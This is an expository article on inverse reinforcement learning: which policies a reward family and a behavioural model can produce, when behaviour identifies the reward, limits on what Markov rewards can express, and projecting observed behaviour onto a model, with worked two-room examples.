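# Inferring reward functions from demonstrations: which behaviours a reward family can produce, and which rewards behaviour can identify

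## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent might be a driver choosing routes, a doctor choosing treatments, a foraging animal or a robot. An analyst watches its choices and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, under which an agent seeking a high score would make roughly the same choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer instead writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it.

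Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult for two reasons. The analyst first has to choose which reward functions to consider and assume how the agent turns a reward into actions, and none of the rewards considered may produce the observed behaviour. If one does, many others usually do too.

### The decision problem

Most of the literature describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied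 by $\gamma^t$. With finitely many states and actions, the transition probabilities and the reward are tables of numbers.

Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over the next state reduces such a reward to the form $r(s,a)$ without changing any values. But the two versions are interchangeable only under the transition probabilities used in the average, so the choice between them matters when the reward is used in a different environment.

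A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Its value from a starting state is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

It is often more useful to know the value of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the Q-function:

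$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The last basic object is the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The probability here is taken over a fixed starting distribution as well as the agent's choices. The policy's overall value is $\sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. The policy and the environment determine $\mu^\pi$, and the reward only supplies the weights in this sum. The entries of $\mu^\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some texts, including *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), multiply them by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to one.

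Suppose a world has two rooms. In either room the agent can stay or switch to the other, both actions always work, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts in room 1 and always stays has an occupancy of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ on staying in room 1, and zero on every other room-action pair. If staying in room 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and nothing else gives any reward, this agent's value is 10. The best an agent starting in room 2 can do is switch immediately and then stay, which gives the same rewards one step later and so has a value of 9.

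### Three models of how an agent acts on its reward

To link a reward to behaviour, the analyst needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a reward into a policy. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard because most algorithms in the field use one of them.

**Exact optimality.** The optimal Q-function $Q^*$ gives the value of each action on the assumption that the agent plays perfectly from the next step on:

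$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An exactly optimal agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in the current state. Barring ties, it therefore does the same thing every time it returns to a state. People don't behave like this, and a model that gives zero probability to most of what they do is hard to fit to data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem statistical degeneracy. The optimal policy also responds awkwardly to gradual changes in the reward, staying the same for a while and then changing abruptly.

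**Soft optimality.** A soft-optimal agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big)\right], \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The number $\lambda > 0$ is the temperature. The solution has a convenient form, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive from the usual step-by-step argument of dynamic programming. A smoothed maximum takes the place of the ordinary one,

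$$V_\lambda(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad Q_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V_\lambda(s'),$$

and the policy is the softmax of the resulting Q-function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

Soft optimality gives every action some probability and better actions more. If one action's value exceeds another's by the temperature $\lambda$, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often. When $\lambda$ is very high, the agent chooses almost uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ falls to zero, the model approaches exact optimality. Unlike exact optimality, soft optimality assigns exactly one policy to each reward.

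**Boltzmann rationality.** The agent applies the same softmax to the ordinary $Q^*$, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda)$. (Skalse and Abate write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$.) Unlike a soft-optimal agent, it does not account for its own future randomness, and evaluates each action as if it will act optimally from the next step on.

In the two rooms, with the reward of 1 for staying in room 1 and a temperature of 1, the three models give these policies:

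| Behavioural model | Stays in room 1 | Switches out of room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Under perfect play, being in room 1 is worth 1 more than being in room 2 (10 against 9), and the Boltzmann-rational agent acts on that gap. For the soft-optimal agent the gap is only about 0.76, because it will sometimes leave room 1 and sometimes stay in room 2. It is therefore less likely than the Boltzmann-rational agent to choose the action that leads to room 1. The difference is small here, but an analyst who assumed the wrong model would still infer a somewhat wrong reward.

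People's choices may look soft-optimal because people allow for their own mistakes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who knows they might miss a connection may prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this preference because it favours plans that still work after a few mistakes.

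Economists derive the same formula from a different model. Their agent is exactly optimal but also responds to passing circumstances that the analyst can't see, such as a mood, an errand or a delay, so its choices look random to the analyst. Kang proves that if these hidden shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities equal those of a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1, whatever the reward and the discount factor. An analyst therefore can't distinguish the two accounts using data on states and actions. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' account because they find it unclear why a person should care how random their own policy is.

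### The inverse problem and its origins

The inverse problem is to find the reward given the environment, the discount factor and the policy. In practice the analyst starts with a record of states and actions rather than a policy, but Cao and colleagues treat estimating the policy from this record as a separate and easier task. The analyst counts how often the agent took each action in each state, and these frequencies converge to the policy $\pi$ if the agent keeps returning to every state. The difficulties of inferring the reward from the policy persist even with unlimited data.

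The question is older than machine learning. The control engineer Rudolf Kalman asked how to find all the performance criteria for which a given control law is optimal. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) gives an exact test for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. A stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its "return difference", a classical measure of how feedback alters a signal going once round the loop, has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency. A control law can therefore keep the system stable without being optimal for any cost of this kind.

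Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, split Kalman's problem into two parts. The "existence" problem is to determine whether a given control law is optimal for any quadratic cost, and the "solution" problem is to find all the costs for which it is optimal. They solve both for tasks of fixed duration. When no quadratic cost makes the control law optimal, they look for the cost whose optimal controller is closest to the observed one.

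Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to recover people's preferences from their choices. Daniel McFadden's 1973 work dealt with one-off choices, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices made over time. Economists call this structural estimation, as opposed to reduced-form modelling, which summarises what people do without any claim about why.

Stuart Russell raised the machine-learning version of the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it. They assumed an exactly optimal agent and described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is always large and includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. They suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

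### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

For some purposes, the reward adds little if the analyst already has the policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. An engineer who wants a machine to do what a person already does in the same environment can treat the inferred reward as just a step towards finding a policy.

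The case for the reward is stronger when the environment is going to change. A policy is a set of responses to one environment, and an agent with fixed aims will respond differently in another. Cao and colleagues trace this argument to the economist Robert Lucas, who objected in 1976 to forecasting the effects of a new government policy from habits people formed under the old one. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past data can't show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and used this to compute how they would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most Danes better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon emissions.

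The same reasoning appears in machine learning. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it came from, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to new dynamics. However, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many rewards fit the same policy, so the one an algorithm returns may give the wrong behaviour under new transition probabilities.

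Sometimes people also want to know the reward for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir, whose 2007 paper is a common source for the Boltzmann-rational model, list preference elicitation as a goal in its own right. Kang mentions health economists who study doctors' treatment decisions to learn how the doctors weigh risk against benefit. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest real-world application so far. A team working with Google Maps fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved the team's measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

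Skalse and Abate conclude that it hardly matters for imitation whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help, but that it does matter when the goal is to learn what a person wants.

### From rewards to behaviours

An analyst rarely considers every possible reward. The usual practice is to choose a reward family, most often weighted sums of known features,

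$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k \phi_k(s,a).$$

For a driver, the features might be travel time, tolls and steep hills, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each one matters. Once the analyst has also fixed a behavioural model, an environment and a discount factor, each choice of weights leads to a policy. The reward family and the behavioural model together define a map from rewards to behaviours. (Under exact optimality, a reward can have several optimal policies, so the map must either break ties by a rule or return a set of policies.) Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as a function of this kind. Rawat and Rust write the map as $\pi = f(\beta, r, p)$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, $r$ is the reward and $p$ is the agent's beliefs about transitions, and ask whether it can be inverted.

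That question has two parts, which match the two halves of Kalman's problem. The first is which policies the map reaches. These policies form the behaviour set, and no reward in the family explains a policy outside it. The second is how many rewards the map sends to the same policy. These rewards form that policy's feasible reward set, which no amount of data on the policy can narrow down.

Even if behaviour identifies the reward exactly within a family, that family may miss nearly every policy an agent might follow. This can happen in a family with a single weight, where each weight may lead to a different policy. Much of the theory assumes that the reward family can produce the demonstrator's behaviour. For example, Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as robust to error only if it can account for any policy the demonstrator might produce. They note that without this condition, what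 a learning algorithm would do is undefined until someone specifies the algorithm further.

The two-room world illustrates both problems. The actions "stay" and "switch" always work, the discount factor is 0.9, and the analyst assumes a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1, but this time the reward is unknown. The record is long enough to establish that the agent stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.7 in room 2. A reward for this world is a table of four numbers, one for each action in each room. An analyst who allows every such table has four unknowns and only two observed frequencies to determine them. If the analyst allows only rewards that give some amount $\theta$ for staying in room 1 and nothing otherwise, a single number has to account for both frequencies.

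## Which behaviours a reward family can produce

Fix the environment and the discount factor, and write $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward family and $f$ for the behavioural model. The behaviour set is the collection of policies that at least one reward in the family produces:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, f(r) : r \in \mathcal{R} \,\}.$$

Under exact optimality, $\mathcal{B}$ includes every policy that is optimal for some reward in the family. If the observed policy lies outside $\mathcal{B}$, the analyst has wrongly specified at least one of the reward family, the behavioural model and the environment. Finding the policy inside $\mathcal{B}$ tells the analyst less when $\mathcal{B}$ excludes few policies, and under some common assumptions it excludes almost none.

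### Exact optimality and the shape of the possible

For an exactly optimal agent, occupancy measures are easier to work with than policies, because the value of a policy is a simple weighted sum of its occupancies. A table of non-negative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a),$$

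where $\rho$ is the starting distribution. The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in $s'$. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting there or by arriving from somewhere else. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build their analysis on this description. Since the constraints are all linear, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Its corners belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

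In the two-room world from the previous section, suppose the agent starts in each room half the time. There are four deterministic policies, with these occupancies:

| Policy | Stay in room 1 | Switch from room 1 | Stay in room 2 | Switch from room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Make for room 1 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make for room 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

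An occupancy measure here has four entries and must satisfy two equations, so the polytope is two-dimensional. It is a quadrilateral, and these are its corners.

A reward assigns each point of the polytope a value, and this value varies linearly across the polytope. The points with the highest value therefore always form a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. A reward of 1 for staying in room 1 gives the four policies values of 5, 9.5, 0 and 0, so it selects the corner "make for room 1". If staying in room 2 also earns a reward of 0.9, then "always stay" has a value of 9.5 too, and the reward selects the edge between those two corners, where the agent always stays in room 1 and does anything in room 2. Any constant reward, including zero, selects the whole polytope, because the occupancies of every policy have the same total.

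An unrestricted family contains the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, so under exact optimality the family excludes nothing. Discarding the zero reward and others that make every policy optimal leaves little that can account for randomised behaviour. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a set of policies is the optimal set of some reward exactly when it contains all the policies that keep to a non-empty list of permitted actions in each state, and no others. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest produces any such set. But a reward can't determine how often the agent should take each permitted action, so no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy.

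The recorded agent stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.7 in room 2. Because it takes both actions in both rooms, its occupancy measure lies in the interior of the figure. The agent can therefore be exactly optimal only under a reward that makes all four corners equally good, which would leave it indifferent between everything it could do.

### Soft optimality and the log-policy reward

A soft-optimal agent randomises without being indifferent, so one might expect this model to be more demanding. With unrestricted rewards on states and actions, it isn't. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and set

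$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the soft value $V_\lambda$ is zero everywhere, then $Q_\lambda = r$, and the equation for the soft value holds:

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a)/\lambda\big) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \lambda \log 1 = 0.$$

The softmax of $Q_\lambda$ is then $\pi$. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) give this argument for a temperature of 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, and the result is also a special case of a theorem of Cao and colleagues. Many other rewards also produce $\pi$, but one is enough to put it in the behaviour set.

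In the two rooms at temperature 1, the log-policy reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's observed frequency. It is −0.22 for staying in room 1 and −1.61 for leaving it, and −0.36 for staying in room 2 and −1.20 for leaving it. Both rooms have the same soft value, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead.

The formula does not contain the transition probabilities or the discount factor. The same reward would therefore produce the same policy in any environment with these states and actions, and a perfect fit is no evidence that the analyst has the environment or the discount factor right. The Boltzmann-rational model can also produce any policy that gives every action positive probability. A suitable reward can be found by setting $Q^*(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and solving the equation that defines $Q^*$ for the reward.

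So a test of fit is uninformative when the reward is unrestricted. The behaviour set excludes only policies that never take some action, and the analyst can approximate those arbitrarily closely by making the reward for that action more and more negative.

### Restrictions that give the test content

To learn anything from a good fit, the analyst has to restrict the family. Counting dimensions gives a rough idea of how much a restriction excludes. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a policy has $n(k-1)$ free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. An unrestricted reward has $nk$ free numbers, while a reward built from weighted features has one per feature. Soft-optimal policies vary smoothly with the weights, so a family with $d$ weights can fill at most $d$ dimensions of the space of policies. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that space has 300 dimensions,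 so a family with ten features excludes almost all policies.

The count doesn't apply when the policy must be exactly optimal, because the policy then changes only in jumps as the weights vary. Apart from ties, such a family can produce only a finite number of policies, however many weights it has.

The previous section ended with a one-feature family that rewards staying in room 1 by some amount $\theta$ and gives nothing otherwise. A policy consists of two staying probabilities, one for each room, so the possible policies form a square. As $\theta$ varies, the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1 traces a curve through this square. Setting $\theta$ to about 0.84 produces the observed staying probability of 0.8 in room 1, but only 0.37 in room 2, where the observed probability is 0.7. No value of $\theta$ gives more than about 0.61 in room 2.

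**Rewards on states only.** Many authors assume that the reward depends on where the agent is, whatever it does there. Let room 1 pay $a$ per step and room 2 pay $b$. Staying and switching now earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. In room 1,

$$Q(1,\text{stay}) - Q(1,\text{switch}) = 0.9\,(V_1 - V_2),$$

and in room 2 the difference has the opposite sign. Both rooms also offer the same pair of destinations, so the soft values are $V_1 = a + C$ and $V_2 = b + C$, with the same number $C = \log(e^{0.9V_1} + e^{0.9V_2})$ in each. Hence $V_1 - V_2 = a - b$, and

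$$\Pr(\text{stay in 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.9(a-b)}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{stay in 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.9(a-b)}}.$$

The two probabilities add up to 1 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A record of 0.8 and 0.2 would fit perfectly, with $a - b$ equal to about 1.54. The actual record of 0.8 and 0.7 adds up to 1.5, so no state-only reward produces it, and more data would not help.

Under a state-only reward, the agent chooses its next room with the same probabilities whichever room it is in. The observed agent chooses room 1 with probability 0.8 if it is already there and 0.3 if it isn't. It seems to dislike moving, which a state-only reward cannot represent.

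Cao and colleagues give a general version of this test. Pick any reference action $a_0$. A soft-optimal policy comes from a state-only reward if and only if some set of numbers $v(s)$, one for each state, satisfies

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]\, v(s')$$

for every state and action. The left side measures how strongly the agent favours $a$ over $a_0$, and the right side has to account for that preference using only the places the two actions lead to. In the two rooms, the frequency in room 1 requires $v(1)$ to be 1.54 higher than $v(2)$, while the frequency in room 2 requires it to be 0.94 lower.

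Under exact optimality, the same family produces different behaviour. If $a > b$, the only optimal policy is to go to room 1, and if $a < b$, it is to go to room 2. If $a = b$, every policy is optimal, including staying in whichever room the agent is in. The behaviour set technically contains every policy, but all except two of the deterministic ones are optimal only when $a = b$.

**A second feature.** State-only rewards in the two rooms have two weights but produce only a one-dimensional set of policies, because adding the same amount to $a$ and $b$ does not change the policy. The number of weights is therefore only an upper limit on the dimension of that set. If the analyst keeps the bonus for being in room 1 and replaces the separate reward for room 2 with a penalty for switching, the family still has two weights but can produce every policy that gives both actions positive probability.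 It reproduces the observed 0.8 and 0.7 exactly, with a bonus of about 0.16 and a switching penalty of about 1.12.

That explanation is plausible, but the perfect fit doesn't support it, because the same two features would have fitted any other pair of frequencies strictly between 0 and 1. The failure of state-only rewards was more informative because it showed that the agent's choice of destination depends on where it already is.

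**Bounded weights.** Limits on the size of the weights matter under soft optimality but usually not under exact optimality. If $a$ and $b$ may differ by at most 1, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 stays in room 1 with a probability between 0.29 and 0.71, so the bound also rules out the record of 0.8 and 0.2. More generally, bounded rewards give every action some minimum probability. Dividing all of an exactly optimal agent's rewards by a thousand doesn't change its behaviour, so a bound on their size excludes nothing. Under soft optimality, dividing the rewards and the temperature by the same number also changes nothing, so a bound on the weights restricts behaviour only once the analyst has fixed the temperature.

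When a restricted reward family can't produce the observed policy, the analyst can still look for the nearest policy the family can produce. The next section covers this search.

### Aims that no Markov reward can express

Every reward so far has been Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. This restriction doesn't rule out any policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$, as the log-policy reward shows. But some behaviour doesn't have that form. For example, an agent might start on a random square of a grid, pick a direction at random and keep going that way. An analyst who counts its moves square by square will find a mixture of directions in the middle of the grid. Some Markov reward reproduces those frequencies exactly, but the resulting agent keeps turning at random. The frequencies match only because the counts leave out how each move depends on the previous one.

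A body of work asks which aims a Markov reward can express at all. Its starting point is the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, made this precise by imagining a designer who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent through a reward. They considered three kinds of task:

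- a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if all of them are optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse;
- an ordering of policies, which a reward expresses if the policies' values from the starting state follow the same order;
- an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length), which a reward expresses if their discounted rewards follow the same order.

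They restricted attention to deterministic policies, and proved that for each kind of task there are cases no Markov reward can express.

In one slightly artificial counterexample, the designer accepts a policy but rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies always have the same value, so no reward can separate them.

In the other kind of failure, any reward that makes all the acceptable policies optimal also makes an unacceptable one optimal. For example, in a world with two states and two actions, the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so taking the same action everywhere is also optimal. A reward can't capture "always move in the same direction" on a grid for the same reason.

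The two-room figure shows this geometrically. Suppose the designer accepts "make for room 1" and "make for room 2" but rejects "always stay" and "always switch". The acceptable policies are at opposite corners. Their average occupancy is 4.75 for staying in each room and 0.25 for switching from each room. A mixture of 95 per cent "always stay" and 5 per cent "always switch" has the same occupancies. Under any reward, the average value of the acceptable policies therefore equals a weighted average of the values of the rejected ones, so the rejected policies can't both be worse than both acceptable ones. No reward can meet even the looser criterion that Abel and colleagues also consider, under which acceptable policies may differ in value so long as each beats every rejected one.

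Abel and colleagues found an efficient way to check whether a reward can pick out a given set of acceptable policies. Their algorithm computes the occupancies of the acceptable policies and of the "fringe", the rejected policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a lower one. Checking the fringe policies is enough because any path of improvements from a rejected policy to the optimum has to pass through the fringe.

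They ran this test on 200 random sets of policies for each data point, in small worlds that had four states and three actions by default. The share of sets that some reward could express was below one in nearly every setting. It was higher under the looser criterion, and it fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from each other. They warn that these trends may be specific to the worlds they chose. A random set of policies also doesn't resemble a typical human aim, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not isolated cases but doesn't measure how often people have them.

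A designer can express more with several rewards than with one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) calls a policy acceptable if its value under each reward reaches a threshold. Two rewards are enough for the example where the agent should take a different action in each state. One gives 1 for action 2 and the other gives −1, and the thresholds require the discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 to lie between 2 and 8. The acceptable policies fall within this range, whereas always taking action 1 gives a count of 0 and always taking action 2 gives a count of 10.

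Miura proves that this works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no accepted policy has the same occupancy as a rejected one. Each rejected policy's occupancy is a corner of the polytope, and a flat cut can always remove one corner without removing any others. One reward per rejected policy is therefore enough, but there can be very many rejected policies, since a world with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $k^n$ deterministic policies.

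### Several goals, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study aims that people plausibly have. They count a reward as expressing an aim only if it ranks all policies correctly, not just the optimal ones. They argue that a learning algorithm rarely finds an optimal policy in a complex environment, so it matters which imperfect policy it chooses.

The first case is an agent with several objectives, each given by a Markov reward. A single Markov reward can express the agent's overall ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes putting safety strictly before speed, maximising whichever objective is doing worst, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. For example, suppose an agent can earn one unit of either of two goods at each step and wants to maximise the smaller total.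 Its best choice depends on what it has already collected, which a Markov reward does not depend on.

Many people are risk-averse. They would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward can have a total that is such a function of another reward's total. At these discount factors, two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order only if one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. None of the standard formulas for risk aversion has this form.

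This result is limited because it covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that a particular environment rules out. In an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to a state and each branch ends in a state that gives no further reward, a designer can choose a reward that produces any totals they like. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would stop working in a different one. The same is true of what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. No single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

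In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst sees how the agent behaves but not how it ranks the policies it rejected. An aim that no Markov reward can express may still lead to a policy that some Markov reward makes optimal. Suppose an agent maximises speed subject to a limit on average fuel use. In a given environment, the theory of Lagrange multipliers implies that its policy is also optimal, perhaps tied with others, for a weighted sum of speed and fuel use. An analyst would find that this reward fits the behaviour well and might conclude that the agent trades fuel for speed at a fixed rate. If the environment changed so that fuel use per mile doubled, the agent would still respect its limit, but the inferred reward would generally predict different behaviour. Finding the observed policy in the behaviour set therefore doesn't show that the agent has an aim of the kind the family describes.

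### Enlarging the state

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply that some of these counterexamples come from how one describes the problem. They ask when a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories, which are complete sequences of observations and actions. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step. Four of the conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under uncertainty. Under the fifth, putting the same first step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them by some factor but never reverse it.

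Under this approach, the unreachable-state example isn't a legitimate goal because it expresses a preference between policies that lead to identical histories. The example with a different action in each state breaks the fifth condition because the first step reverses the designer's preference. After action 1 the designer prefers action 2, and after action 2 prefers action 1.

Bowling and colleagues note that a later paper by Abel and others removes this counterexample by constructing a richer state. For example, if the state records the agent's last move as well as its position, a reward of 1 for repeating that move expresses the task "always move in the same direction". An analyst who also recorded the last move would recover the pattern that is lost when moves are counted separately for each square.

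The same treatment works for some cases of caution. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, the agent first receives a random payment of 0 or 1, then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov policy can do this if the state includes the first payment, but not otherwise.

Limits on averages are harder to remove. Suppose a commuter wants the quickest journey but must keep average spending under some amount. The commuter prefers a slow bus within the limit to a fast taxi above it. Now suppose that, with either option, the commuter walks to work for free on a random half of the days. If that brings average spending on the taxi under the limit, the commuter prefers the taxi. This breaks the classical axiom of independence, which says that mixing both options with the same third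 one should not change which is better. Recording more of the past doesn't restore independence, because the limit applies to an average over outcomes that mostly never happen.

To enlarge the state, the analyst has to guess which parts of the past matter to the agent. Recording the last move on a grid with four directions multiplies the number of states by four, so the analyst must estimate four times as many probabilities from the same data. At the extreme, the state could include the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward then exists for any preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms, because the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step improves the history so far. But a state that contains the whole history never occurs twice in the same record, so the analyst could no longer estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each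 action in each state.

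## Projecting observed behaviour onto the set

Projection replaces an observed policy that lies outside the behaviour set with the closest policy inside it. The distance between the two is the misfit.

Which policy is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. For soft-optimal agents the usual measure is the KL divergence between trajectories. Let $P_E(\tau)$ be the probability that the demonstrator produces the trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a soft-optimal agent with reward weights $\theta$ does. Then

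$$D(P_E, P_\theta) = \sum_\tau P_E(\tau) \log \frac{P_E(\tau)}{P_\theta(\tau)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the model and the demonstrator produce every trajectory equally often. It becomes large when the model gives a low probability to something the demonstrator often does. For exactly optimal agents, the divergence is usually infinite and therefore of little use.

### One choice among three options

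Suppose an agent chooses once among three options whose only feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal agent with weight $\theta$ chooses them with probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$. For every $\theta$, the square of the middle probability equals the product of the other two, so the behaviour set is a curve in the triangle of possible choice probabilities. An agent with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 is well off this curve, since $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

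For this agent the divergence works out as

$$D(P_E, P_\theta) = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta} + e^{2\theta}\big) - 0.9\,\theta - 0.943.$$

The number 0.9 is the average feature value of the observed choices, and 0.943 is the entropy of the observed shares, which the weight doesn't affect. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta}}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{2\theta}} = 0.9.$$

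The left side is the average feature value of the model's choices, so the best weight makes the model's average equal the observed average. That weight is about −0.15, and the misfit there is 0.148 nats.

| Feature value of the option | Observed share | Projected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.285 |

The projected agent chooses the middle option more than three times as often as the real agent does. The real agent seems to avoid that option, but this family can only represent a preference for more or less of the feature. The small negative weight reflects the real agent's slight lean towards 0.

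### Why the averages agree

The same result holds for decisions over time when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The derivation is simplest for a fixed number of steps $T$ without discounting.

The demonstrator and the model agent live in the same environment, so the starting and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio $P_E(\tau)/P_\theta(\tau)$. This leaves only the choices:

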